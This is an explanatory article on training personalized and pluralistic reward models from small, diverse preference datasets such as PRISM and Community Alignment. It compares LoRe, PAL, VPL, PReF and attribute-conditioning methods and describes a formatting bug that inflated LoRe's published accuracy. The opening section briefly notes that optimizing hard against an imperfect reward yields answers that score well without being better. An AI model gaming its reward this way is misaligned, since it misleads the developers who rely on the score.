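# Training personalized and pluralistic reward models on small, diverse preference datasets

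## Reward models, comparisons and the small diverse datasets

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for answers people would like more. AI developers use reward models as a cheaper substitute for human judges. They first train a language model on a large body of text, then on example answers that people wrote. Then they have it generate new answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A penalty for moving away from the original language model limits the adjustment, because optimizing hard against an imperfect score tends to produce answers that score well without being any better.

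The reward model learns from comparisons, also called preference pairs, in which one person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. In their running example, a user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and the user preferred the second. Personalization is unnecessary for that pair, but it can matter for questions about abortion or how to console someone, where people may prefer different answers.

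### From choices to scores

Most reward models of this kind turn scores into probabilities with a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of answer A to prompt $x$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a single score has no meaning by itself. Suppose A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.4. The gap is 1 and $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, so the probability that the person picks A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. The probability is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

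Training infers the scores from people's choices. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. If the person picked A in the example, the loss is 0.31 and training slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the person picked B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap almost three times as strongly. Over many comparisons, training brings the predicted shares of choices as close to the observed shares as the network allows.

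A shared reward model, which uses one scoring function for everybody, predicts poorly when people disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose Ana picks the religious reply 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of +2 between her scores for the two replies, and Ben picks the secular reply equally often, a gap of −2. A shared model can only assign one gap to the two replies. If Ana and Ben contribute equally, half the choices go each way and the best-fitting gap is 0, so the model gives each of them a 50% chance of picking either reply.

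If the pool has three people like Ana and one like Ben, the religious reply wins 69% of the choices and the best-fitting reward gap is 0.8. The shared model ranks the religious reply first for everyone, and Ben disagrees with that ranking 88% of the time. The religious reply would also win 69% of the choices if all four people had the same mild preference for it. Without a record of who made each choice, we can't distinguish these two cases, however much data we collect on this pair.

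A personalized reward model needs that record because its scores change with the user. Pluralistic reward models are the broader category, covering any model or set of models that keeps the differing preferences of several people or groups instead of averaging them.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets supply such records on a useful scale. The older one comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Each participant first completed a survey that asked for demographics, a short statement of personal values, and instructions for how an AI model should behave. Participants also rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity.

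Participants then normally had six conversations with AI models: two about anything, two about something tied to their values, and two about something controversial where they live. The 8,011 conversations involve 21 models. Up to four models replied to the opening message, in about 50 words or less, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, and at every later turn the participant rated two replies from that model. These two replies are more alike than replies from different models, and their ratings are closer together.

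Kirk and colleagues drew samples of at least 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, though some skew remained. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies to spread participants across regions. Participants overall still lean White, Western and educated.

The survey answers suggest where people disagree. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. The average was only 54 for whether an AI model should reflect their own values, with answers spread widely on both sides. PRISM is less useful for comparing how two people judge the same thing, because each prompt has a single annotator, so Kirk and colleagues had to look for near-identical prompts. They found, for example, a cluster asking whether God exists, written by seven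 religious and seven irreligious participants, and reported that differences in preference persist even when the topic is the same.

Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built largely at Meta, partly fills that gap. It holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At each turn, the annotator picks the best of four answers, which a single model generated using a method meant to make them differ. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator contributed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. Annotators wrote explanations of their choices for 44% of the comparisons.

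### How large is small?

Figures for the size of PRISM run from under 17,000 comparisons to about 110,000. Most of them are correct for whatever their authors counted.

Zhang and colleagues list PRISM at 27,172 comparisons, which is the number of turns at which a participant rated a set of replies. Participants rated 68,371 replies in total. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, count pairs of replies and arrive at about 57,900. Four rated replies yield six pairs, three yield three and two yield one. The 8,011 opening turns average 3.75 replies and give roughly 42,000 pairs, and about 19,000 later turns add one pair each, for a total of about 61,000. Verhoeven and colleagues leave out tied ratings, which probably explains why their count is lower than 61,000.

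Community Alignment is converted differently. Its annotators pick the best of four responses, which ranks the winner above the other three but doesn't rank those three against each other, so each choice yields three pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues get 137,000 pairs from the balanced, English-only part. Applying the same rule to the full dataset gives about 700,000.

| Unit | PRISM | Community Alignment |
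|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 (1,396 with conversations) | 3,603 |
| Turns with a judgement | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Individually rated answers | 68,371 | none |
| Pairs | about 57,900 | about 700,000 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median turns per person | 19 | 67 |

The lowest figure, 16,705 pairs, is for PersonalRewardBench. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues built this test set in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) by filtering PRISM and a second source. They dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10% and users with fewer than five pairs, which left 52,580 pairs. They then used a language model to remove questions that leave little room for taste, such as sorting a list of numbers, which left 26,663. Finally, they removed every pair on which five AI judges all agreed, leaving 16,705 pairs from about 720 people.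 (The paper gives the starting point as 68,371 pairs, but that is the number of rated replies, so "pairs" appears to be a mistake.) The filtering deliberately makes the benchmark harder. Held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons outside the training data for which a model picks the answer the user preferred, therefore means something different here than on all 57,900 pairs. Later work, such as *P-GenRM* (2026), evaluates on the same filtered set.

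The highest figure comes entirely from simulated preferences. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate the 1,500 PRISM participants based on their survey profiles, producing about 110,000 preferences.

Even an accurate count of pairs somewhat overstates how much information the data contain. If a participant's ratings put four replies in the order A, B, C, D, those four ratings determine the preference in all six pairs. The average PRISM participant supplies about 41 pairs, but they come from around six conversations, and Ryan and colleagues note that several pairs from one person are likely to concern the same topic. For learning a person's general taste, the effective sample size is closer to six than to 41.

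General reward models can draw on far more data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them, roughly 450 times the number in PRISM and 37 times the number in Community Alignment. Human annotators took part only in the stage that produced about one million of the pairs. In the much larger stage that followed, language models and reward models did all the selecting and labelling.

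Not every current project works at that scale. *RightDiff*, a general reward model from November 2026, uses roughly half of a pool of about 109,000 pairs. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, run their main experiments on 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots. Next to these, Community Alignment is not small in total, but in both datasets each person contributes only a small amount.

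### What the comparisons have to teach

The number of comparisons also doesn't reflect what the network learned beforehand. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, which typically has 4,096 entries in a model with 7 billion parameters. The simplest reward model multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers call the language model a frozen backbone when they reuse its representations without training it further. Fitting the weights under a Bradley–Terry model is then a logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the two answers being compared.

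That is a much easier task than learning what text means, but one person's 41 pairs are still far too few to determine 4,096 weights. Methods for small data therefore learn most of what remains from all users together and only a little from each individual. In *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026), the part that learns PRISM users' preferences has about 100,000 parameters and runs on an ordinary processor, while the language models stay unchanged. Other researchers adjust the backbone slightly. Verhoeven and colleagues, for example, train small add-on matrices that amount to 2% of the parameters of a one-billion-parameter model. A reward model reported as "trained from thousands of comparisons" has therefore nearly always been trained first on an enormous pool of text, and sometimes on a large pool of other people's preferences, before being adapted with those comparisons.

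The adaptation can use stated facts about a user or the user's past choices. Attribute conditioning gives the reward model facts such as the user's country, survey answers or a written profile. PRISM suits this approach well because it has 77 recorded fields per participant, compared with 28 in Community Alignment, by Verhoeven and colleagues' count. Attribute conditioning works even for users who have never made a comparison, provided that the facts predict their preferences. The alternative is to infer a latent user type, usually a short list of numbers, from the user's choices. A latent type can capture preferences that no questionnaire asks about, but the model can't infer one for new users until they have made some choices. PEARL combines the two approaches and gives more weight to the stated facts when its predictions for a user have been poor.

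Kirk and colleagues suggested using their data to train personalized or collective models and to calibrate AI judges, but left open which use would be best. Researchers have since used the data for different purposes.

- Those who favour latent types hold that tastes vary in a few recurring ways, which many users with few comparisons each can jointly reveal, so that a handful of choices is enough to place a new person.
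- Those who favour attribute conditioning hold that what people state about themselves can make up for the comparisons they never gave.
- Sceptics of personalization hold that diverse comparisons mostly teach a shared model to judge this kind of conversation better, and that fitting individuals adds little on top.
- A further camp would hardly train on the small dataset at all, and would use it to test models, or as a target set, a small trusted sample that determines how much each example in a much larger collection should count.

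## The case for training: structure shared by many users with few comparisons each

People who favour latent types assume that users' tastes, though different in countless details, vary mostly along a few dimensions, such as brief versus thorough or warm versus matter-of-fact. If they are right, no user has to supply enough comparisons to train their own reward model. Everyone's comparisons together provide the evidence for what the dimensions are, and a new user only has to supply enough to show where they stand on each.

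Recommender systems have long relied on structure shared by many users. They predict how someone will rate a film they haven't seen by finding a few patterns in everybody's ratings and estimating how strongly each pattern applies to that person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, which introduced a method called PReF, also cites psychological research that describes musical taste with five factors. The paper points out that training a separate reward model for each user would typically take thousands of comparisons per person. Sorting people into fixed groups takes far fewer but treats everyone in a group alike. A model with a few continuous dimensions can place a user anywhere between the extremes of each one and still needs only a few comparisons from them.

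The number of comparisons needed from each user depends on whether the shared dimensions are right. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, simulated annotators whose values were weightings of six moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The fitting procedure started with the correct six dimensions and estimated only each annotator's weights. With 20 comparisons per annotator, the resulting reward models ranked 86% to 91% of new answer pairs as the annotator's true values implied. Researchers working with real people have to find the dimensions first.

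Freedman wants such models to serve as a jury that votes on an AI system's answers. If a society's values shift, developers could keep the dimensions and estimate weights for new jurors, which takes much less work than retraining a reward model.

### LoRe step by step

Bose, Xiong and colleagues, in *LoRe*, a 2025 workshop paper, give the idea its simplest form. The name is short for low-rank reward modeling.

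LoRe starts with a frozen backbone, here the existing reward model Skywork-Reward. The backbone turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, which the researchers can compute once and store. LoRe then learns a reward basis, a small set of $K$ scoring functions that all users share. Each function is a complete reward model of the simplest kind, a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. Bose and colleagues tried values of $K$ between 2 and 50 and picked the best on validation data.

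A user $u$ has one weight for each basis function, and the user's personal score for answer A is the weighted average of the basis scores:

$$r_u(x,A) = w_{u,1}\,b_1(x,A) + w_{u,2}\,b_2(x,A) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,b_K(x,A)$$

The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two personal scores into a probability, as it does for a shared reward model.

In the earlier example, Ana and Ben disagree about the religious and the secular reply to a grieving user. Suppose the first basis function scores the religious reply 2 points above the secular one and the second scores it 2 points below. Ana's weights are then (1, 0) and Ben's are (0, 1), and the model predicts 88% of each person's choices correctly. For a third user with weights (0.75, 0.25), the gap between the two replies' scores is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that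 this person picks the religious reply.

LoRe's training adjusts the basis functions and the weights of all seen users together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Changing Ana's weights affects only the predictions for Ana, but changing a basis function affects the predictions for everyone who gives it weight. People with similar tastes therefore shape the same function, even if they never saw the same prompt. Researchers don't specify what the functions should measure, so they have to work out afterwards what each one rewards.

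For a new user, LoRe keeps the basis fixed and fits only the user's weights. Suppose the new user makes three choices like Ana and Ben's and picks the religious reply twice. The best-fitting probability is 2/3, which corresponds to a gap of 0.69 and weights of about (0.67, 0.33).

If the user picks the religious reply all three times, the weights go to (1, 0) and the predicted probability stops at 88%. Without the limits on the weights, the best-fitting gap would grow without end and the predicted probability would approach 100% after only three choices. But the limits also make every user's scoring function a weighted average of the basis functions, so LoRe can't represent someone whose tastes fall outside the range those functions cover. With a single basis function, everyone gets the same scores. PReF and Freedman both allow negative weights, so one function can serve both people who like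 a quality and people who dislike it.

### Counting what the data must determine

Sharing reward functions across users reduces the number of parameters to learn. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, retrained LoRe on 1,029 PRISM users. A separate linear reward model for each user would have 4,096 weights, or 4,214,784 in all. With a basis of eight, the shared functions take 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 parameters and the users take 8 × 1,029 = 8,232, for a total of 41,000, about a hundredth as many. Each new user adds eight weights instead of 4,096, and only seven are free because the eight must sum to one.

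This makes the new user's part of the problem small, but the shared part is still large for a dataset like PRISM. Bose and colleagues trained on 643 PRISM users with an average of 3.84 examples each, or about 2,470 examples in total. A basis of eight for those users has 37,912 numbers. An "example" may be a whole conversation, since the average is close to half of the seven conversations per person. Even then, at PRISM's usual rate of about seven pairs per conversation, there would be fewer than 18,000 pairs.

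When a basis has more parameters than there are training comparisons, many different bases fit the training data almost perfectly, and most of them predict new choices badly. Eldagla and colleagues saw this on Community Alignment, where LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training comparisons but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones. The argument from shared structure therefore also requires a frozen backbone that represents, in an accessible form, the qualities people disagree about, and some limit on how closely training fits the data.

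### Other ways to place a user

*PAL* (Chen et al.) models each user as a mixture of prototype users. In one version, every user has an ideal point in a space of answers, and an answer scores higher the closer it lies to that point. This can capture a preference for moderation, such as for medium-length answers, whereas a linear score that rewards length always favors longer ones. For a new user, the model has to learn only one weight per prototype.

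Chen et al. report that, on summaries of Reddit posts, PAL was 1.7% more accurate than the previous best method for users seen in training and 36% more accurate for unseen users. They also analyse mathematically how sharing prototypes reduces the number of comparisons each user must give.

Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a second network, the encoder, instead of fitting weights for each new user. The encoder reads the comparisons a person has already made and summarizes them as a list of numbers, the latent user type, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Placing a new user is therefore almost instantaneous, but when comparisons are sparse, the encoder can produce nearly the same summary for everyone. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's accuracy barely changed when they gave it more comparisons from a new user. VPL plateaued similarly in the PReF experiments with simulated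 users. It beat the unpersonalized model's answers 78% of the time after 5 comparisons and 80% after both 10 and 20, while PReF went from 77% to 83% and then 85%.

PReF has the same weighted-sum form as LoRe. Its main additions are a way to initialize training and a way to choose which questions a new user answers. Fitting basis functions and user weights together is unstable because the two multiply each other, and different random starts can lead to different solutions. PReF therefore starts with a table of preferences that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. It gets its first estimates from singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few patterns, and then refines them with ordinary training.

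The table works only if many people judged the same pairs. PRISM has almost no such overlap, which is why the PReF experiments relied on simulated choices. Community Alignment is closer to what the method requires.

For a new user, PReF finds the direction in which that person's weights are most uncertain and generates two answers that differ along it. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. PRISM and Community Alignment can't offer this advantage by themselves, because their participants made their comparisons before anyone knew which ones would be useful.

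Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the reward basis but look for starting weights that a small correction can adapt to almost anyone. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, adjusts the starting weights by one step on 10% of a training user's comparisons and measures the loss on the other 90%. It then updates the starting weights and the basis functions to reduce that loss. A new user's weights begin at the learned starting values and need only one or a few steps.

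The method also puts more emphasis on users whose choices it still predicts poorly after the adjustment. Cai and colleagues tested each component by removing it. On PRISM, accuracy for unseen users fell from 64.9% to 63.1% without the learned starting point, and to 63.8% when a single small network replaced the basis. Removing the emphasis on hard-to-predict users lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, no more than the typical variation between random splits. Using more than two basis functions made no noticeable difference.

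PReF uses its uncertainty about a new user's weights to choose questions, but its predictions rest on a single best estimate of those weights. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, build the uncertainty into the predictions. An encoder turns each of a user's comparisons into a bell curve in a space of preferences. The method combines these into one curve for the user, giving narrower curves more weight. In one example, a user with 19 consistent comparisons gets a narrow curve and a user with three gets a wide one. Each basis function also has a curve in this space, and a user's weight on it depends on how closely the two curves match.

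The method also predicts probabilities closer to 50% when the basis functions disagree. If a user puts equal weight on two functions that give gaps of +3 and −1 for a pair of answers, the average gap is 1, and LoRe would predict 73%. Lee and colleagues divide the gap by a factor that grows with the disagreement, here about 1.6, which lowers the prediction to 65%. On PRISM, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a shared model. Computing a new user's weights took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that have to fit them.

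### LoRe's PRISM result and the formatting error

The result that made the strongest case for shared structure on real people came from LoRe. Bose and colleagues removed PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations and split the rest at random into 643 seen and 643 unseen users. They used half of each person's data for fitting, which left under four examples per person, and tested on the other half. The whole procedure ran 20 times with different random splits. The published held-out accuracies, in per cent, are:

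| Model | Seen users | Unseen users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model, no further training | 58.8 | 57.3 | 58.0 |
| Shared reward model | 64.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 | 61.4 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 64.9 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

PAL nearly matches LoRe on seen users, so almost all of LoRe's lead comes from unseen users, whose data was not used to train the basis. VPL and PAL both do worse than the shared model on unseen users. LoRe beats the shared model by 10 points with about four examples from each unseen user, as we would expect if users' preferences share structure.

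However, Eldagla and colleagues found a serious error in the code that Bose and colleagues released. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the backbone with brackets, quotation marks and commas that the chosen answers didn't have. A model could pick the preferred answer from the punctuation without learning anything about preferences. The held-out comparisons had the same flaw, so testing on them couldn't reveal it. The basis also became useless, because all its functions converged on the difference in formatting.

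Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way and discarded the 151 turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected answer. Held-out accuracy then fell from about 98% to about 59%, which matches the pretrained reward model's accuracy.

They fixed a second error. LoRe's code can pull the basis towards the pretrained reward model's scoring weights, but it had loaded values from an unrelated internal layer instead. The same mistake affected the pretrained baseline, which may be why Bose and colleagues report 56.8% for the pretrained model on Reddit summaries, while Cai and colleagues measured 62.6% for a Skywork model of the same generation.

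The fall from 98% to 59% almost certainly occurred on PRISM, although the appendix that reports it doesn't name the dataset. In the same paper, the pretrained model scores 59.0% on PRISM and about 64% on Community Alignment. Eldagla and colleagues also mention that they had to recompute their PRISM embeddings because of the formatting error.

Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence with the LoRe team indicating that the error affected the published accuracies, but they don't explain why the published 71% was so much lower than the 98%. The shared model in the table is also a linear function of the same embeddings, so it could have exploited the brackets just as easily, yet it scored only 62.5%. Either the published models ran on differently prepared data, or the error took another form in that experiment.

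Eldagla and colleagues don't mention a public revision of the LoRe paper. Their 59% can't simply replace the 71% in the table, because they used a different split of PRISM, with 1,029 seen users. But without a corrected version of the original experiment, the 71% shouldn't count as evidence that shared structure helps new users.

### What later experiments found

Cai et al. and Lee et al. each reran LoRe, PAL and VPL on PRISM alongside their own methods. Figures can be compared only within a column, because the experiments use different backbones and form pairs differently. All figures are overall accuracies in per cent.

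| Model | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no further training | 58.0 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Shared reward model | 62.5 | 64.4 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 61.4 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 64.9 | 61.5 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| The column's new method | (LoRe) | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The formatting error probably didn't carry over into either rerun. Cai and colleagues follow LoRe's rule for selecting users and use embeddings from Skywork models, but their best accuracy is 65.3%, far below what a model could reach by detecting brackets. Lee and colleagues made their own pairs from the highest- and lowest-rated answers in each PRISM interaction. They also retrained a whole small language model, which would easily have learned to detect stray punctuation.

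LoRe no longer beats the shared model in either rerun. It is 1.4 points behind in one and level in the other. The two new methods beat the shared model slightly. Meta Reward Modeling scores 65.3% with a newer Skywork backbone. With the older one, which most of the baselines use, it scores 64.9%, half a point above the shared model. Cai and colleagues themselves conclude that most personalized methods improve little on the shared model and have trouble extracting strong signals about individuals from so little data.

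The uncertainty-aware method has a larger lead, 1.7 points, but that lead depends heavily on the cautious loss. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the same design scores 58.2% on PRISM, below the shared model. Part of the benefit may therefore come from not overfitting noisy choices, which a shared model might also be able to learn. Lee and colleagues didn't test a shared model with a comparable safeguard.

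LoRe does somewhat better on the Reddit summaries. The experiments train on only 20 seen users, but each supplies 100 or 150 comparisons. With 100 each, Bose and colleagues reported 65.6% for LoRe and 60.0% for the shared model. LoRe also led in the reruns, by 0.5 points in Cai and colleagues' and 1.8 in Lee and colleagues'. With 150 each, those leads were 0.5 and 0.8 points. So a basis may help a little when individuals provide far more data than a typical PRISM participant, although 20 summary-raters provide little evidence about people with different values.

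The methods look best on PersonalLLM, a dataset whose users are artificial. Each user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, and researchers can make the mixtures more or less alike. For the most diverse users, Lee and colleagues' method scored 95.3% and the shared model 90.4%. Bose and colleagues reported 93.8% for LoRe and 86.4% for the shared model, but when Lee and colleagues reran LoRe, it scored 89.0%, below the shared model. These users fit the assumption exactly, because their preferences are combinations of ten scoring functions. A good method can evidently find this structure from 45 comparisons per seen user, and work out where a new user fits from nine. The much smaller gains on PRISM could mean that people's tastes don't reduce to a few dimensions, or that they do, but a handful of noisy conversations per person is too little data to find those dimensions.

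## The case for training: conditioning on what is known about the user

Language models are trained on text by and about people of different ages, faiths, countries and professions, so they learn a good deal about what such people tend to like. Supporters of attribute conditioning argue that, with this knowledge, one sentence about a user can replace many comparisons. Suppose a new user writes that she is a nurse who wants short answers without small talk. A language model can infer what that implies for thousands of different prompts. A latent user type could reflect her dislike of small talk only after she had chosen between answers that differed in how much they contained.

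*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes the general problem as estimating $P(y \mid x, r)$, the probability that person $r$ makes choice $y$ when shown $x$, which here is a prompt with two answers. A model can't take in a whole person, so it needs a description of $r$, such as demographic facts, a written account of the person's values, or a few of their past ratings. The description is useful only if it improves on $P(y \mid x)$, the prediction a model can make from the prompt and answers alone.

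### Demographic fields

PRISM records age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency and region. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) lists political stance, which PRISM lacks, among Community Alignment's fields.

One objection to conditioning on a user's group is that people within a group differ. Suppose 65% of churchgoers choose like Ana, who picks the religious reply 88% of the time, and 35% choose like Ben, who picks the secular reply 88% of the time, with the proportions reversed among everyone else. A model that predicts the religious reply for every churchgoer and the secular reply for the rest is right 61% of the time. Predictions based on each person's own preference would be right 88% of the time. So even when groups differ this much, knowing the group gives less than a third of the improvement over guessing that knowing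 the person's own preference would.

The prompt may also contain some of the information that the demographic fields would add. In the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues found that older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people, and that participants outside the United States asked about abortion less. But these tendencies were mild. In 84% of the clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample. Demographics could therefore still give a model information that isn't in the prompt.

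Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this on PRISM. They described each opening reply by features such as length, use of lists, refusal phrases and similarity to the prompt, and fitted one set of weights for all participants. This shared model ranked 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding participants' demographics and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.85). Extra information can lower accuracy when the model learns chance patterns among the training participants that don't hold for new ones.

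Their model had to learn what age or religion implies from PRISM alone, though, so the test is weak evidence about a language model's prior knowledge. Ryan and colleagues came closer to testing that knowledge by prompting Llama models, Meta's open-weight language models, to predict which of two answers a given participant preferred. Adding demographic facts to the prompt raised accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 52.8% to 54.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 54.4% to 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The 95% intervals extend about 1.2 points either way, so only the smallest model clearly improved. If knowledge about people were responsible, we would expect the largest model to benefit most. *P-GenRM* repeated the comparison with the two larger sizes and found that demographics added 0.4 and 0.1 points, gains too small to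 distinguish from noise.

Results for other kinds of judgement are less consistent. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models on five datasets to predict how individual Americans rated texts. The models couldn't reproduce people's ratings from sociodemographic facts alone and learned mainly from examples of each person's ratings. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), however, found that demographics and survey answers did help predict how individuals rate toxic comments. The most useful facts were a person's race and whether they considered toxic comments a problem. Toxicity may be a favourable case, because insults often target a group the rater may belong to, whereas race and religion have much less bearing on a choice between two replies about travel plans.

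Stereotyping is a separate worry from low accuracy, because the errors fall on particular people. In the churchgoer example, the 35% who choose like Ben would get a wrong prediction 88% of the time because of the group they belong to. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had some of them talk to a model with their demographics in its prompt. They rated those conversations 52 out of 100 on average, compared with about 59 for a model that knew nothing about them. Prompted models also wrote shorter replies, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Participants also found methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history less acceptable (52.5 on average) than methods that ask for preferences or ratings (74.2).

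Some users won't supply these facts. In PRISM, 86 of the 1,500 participants declined to give their ethnicity and 59 their religion, while almost everyone gave their age and gender. These were paid volunteers in a university study, and customers of a commercial product may well be more guarded. *When the Majority is Wrong* suggests collecting only the few facts that matter, or asking survey questions whose answers correlate with group membership but don't establish it. Developers could also let users describe themselves in whatever terms they choose.

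### The user's own words

In the opening survey, PRISM participants described their own preferences through importance ratings, a statement of values and instructions to the AI. This answers much of the objection about stereotypes, because participants decided for themselves what to mention. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning PRISM-X participants the instructions they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences. Just under half edited it when invited to, mostly lightly.

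People can hold stable views about what they want and still choose by other criteria. After each conversation, PRISM participants rated how well the best opening reply met the qualities from the survey, and how much each quality had mattered in choosing it. Kirk and colleagues found that these two sets of ratings generally agreed closely with each other but correlated only weakly with the importance ratings from the survey. They suggested that the conversation topics, the models or the task design might explain the weak correlation. *Drift* (2025), a paper on personalizing a model's answers as it generates them, cites a possible mismatch between survey answers and choices as one reason for using PRISM only as a qualitative benchmark.

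The weak correlation concerns ratings of qualities, so stated priorities might still predict the scores that participants gave to whole replies. To test this, Chen and colleagues built a simple text measure for each of seven qualities, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. They then checked whether scores rose more with a measure among people who valued that quality more. The average effect was only 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08.

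The result changed when Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the reply. For instance, people who gave creativity a high priority tended to score a model higher if others had found it creative. The effect averaged 0.93 points across the seven qualities, and it largely disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality. So participants did know something about their own tastes, and part of the apparent gap between their stated priorities and their choices came from crude measurement.

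The survey also never asked about length, the feature that mattered most. Among replies to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average. Participants often mentioned length in their written feedback, and those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave it less weight. Participants' rankings of the abstract qualities didn't predict this weight at all. A model can use a request for shorter answers directly to choose between two replies, but to use a wish for helpful answers, it must first predict what the user finds helpful.

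None of this information improved predictions much. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of adding the importance ratings, and none detectably raised accuracy. Similarity between a reply and the user's instructions to the AI added 0.06 points, and feedback from other conversations added 0.13. Only the feedback gain had a 95% interval that excluded zero (0.02 to 0.24). A more flexible shared model that used no personal information gained 1.11 points.

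A capable language model might get more out of the same words than a formula based on text features can. *P-GenRM* gave OpenAI's o3 model different facts about the user and had it judge a 15% sample of PRISM. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five runs.

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 62.4 |
| Self-description | 63.2 |
| Demographic facts | 63.3 |
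| Importance of each quality | 63.6 |
| Persona inferred from past choices | 64.0 |
| Instructions to the AI | 64.2 |
| Persona, instructions and importance together | 66.2 |

Every input helped, and it makes sense that instructions written for an AI helped more than a general statement of values. But the single inputs are within about a point of each other and the table has no error bars, so the ranking could easily change on another sample. Participants also appear to have given the importance figures after a conversation, to explain a choice, since the team calls them "choice attributes", PRISM's name for those ratings. If so, a deployed model wouldn't have them before the choice, which makes the 66.2% harder to rely on.

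### Profiles written from past choices

A language model can also write the description after reading the user's choices. This takes some comparisons, as inferring a latent type does, but it produces text that the user can read and correct. Users don't need to know why they prefer what they prefer. But their choices come without reasons, and someone who picks the shorter and more cautious of two replies may have wanted brevity, caution or neither.

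Ryan and colleagues designed SynthesizeMe for users with about 5 to 15 comparisons. It deals with the missing reasons by guessing them and testing the guesses:

1. A language model sees one of the user's prompts with both answers, but not the user's choice. It explains which answer the user might prefer and why, then makes a prediction. The method throws away the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
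2. The model reads the surviving explanations along with the choices and writes a persona, a short description of what this person seems to want. An automatic procedure has tuned the instructions for writing personas on a separate group of PRISM users.
3. The model predicts the user's choices again, this time with the persona in view. Over ten more trials, the method selects the past comparisons that are most useful as examples.
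4. The persona and the examples go into the prompt of a judge, which then predicts the user's choice between two new answers.

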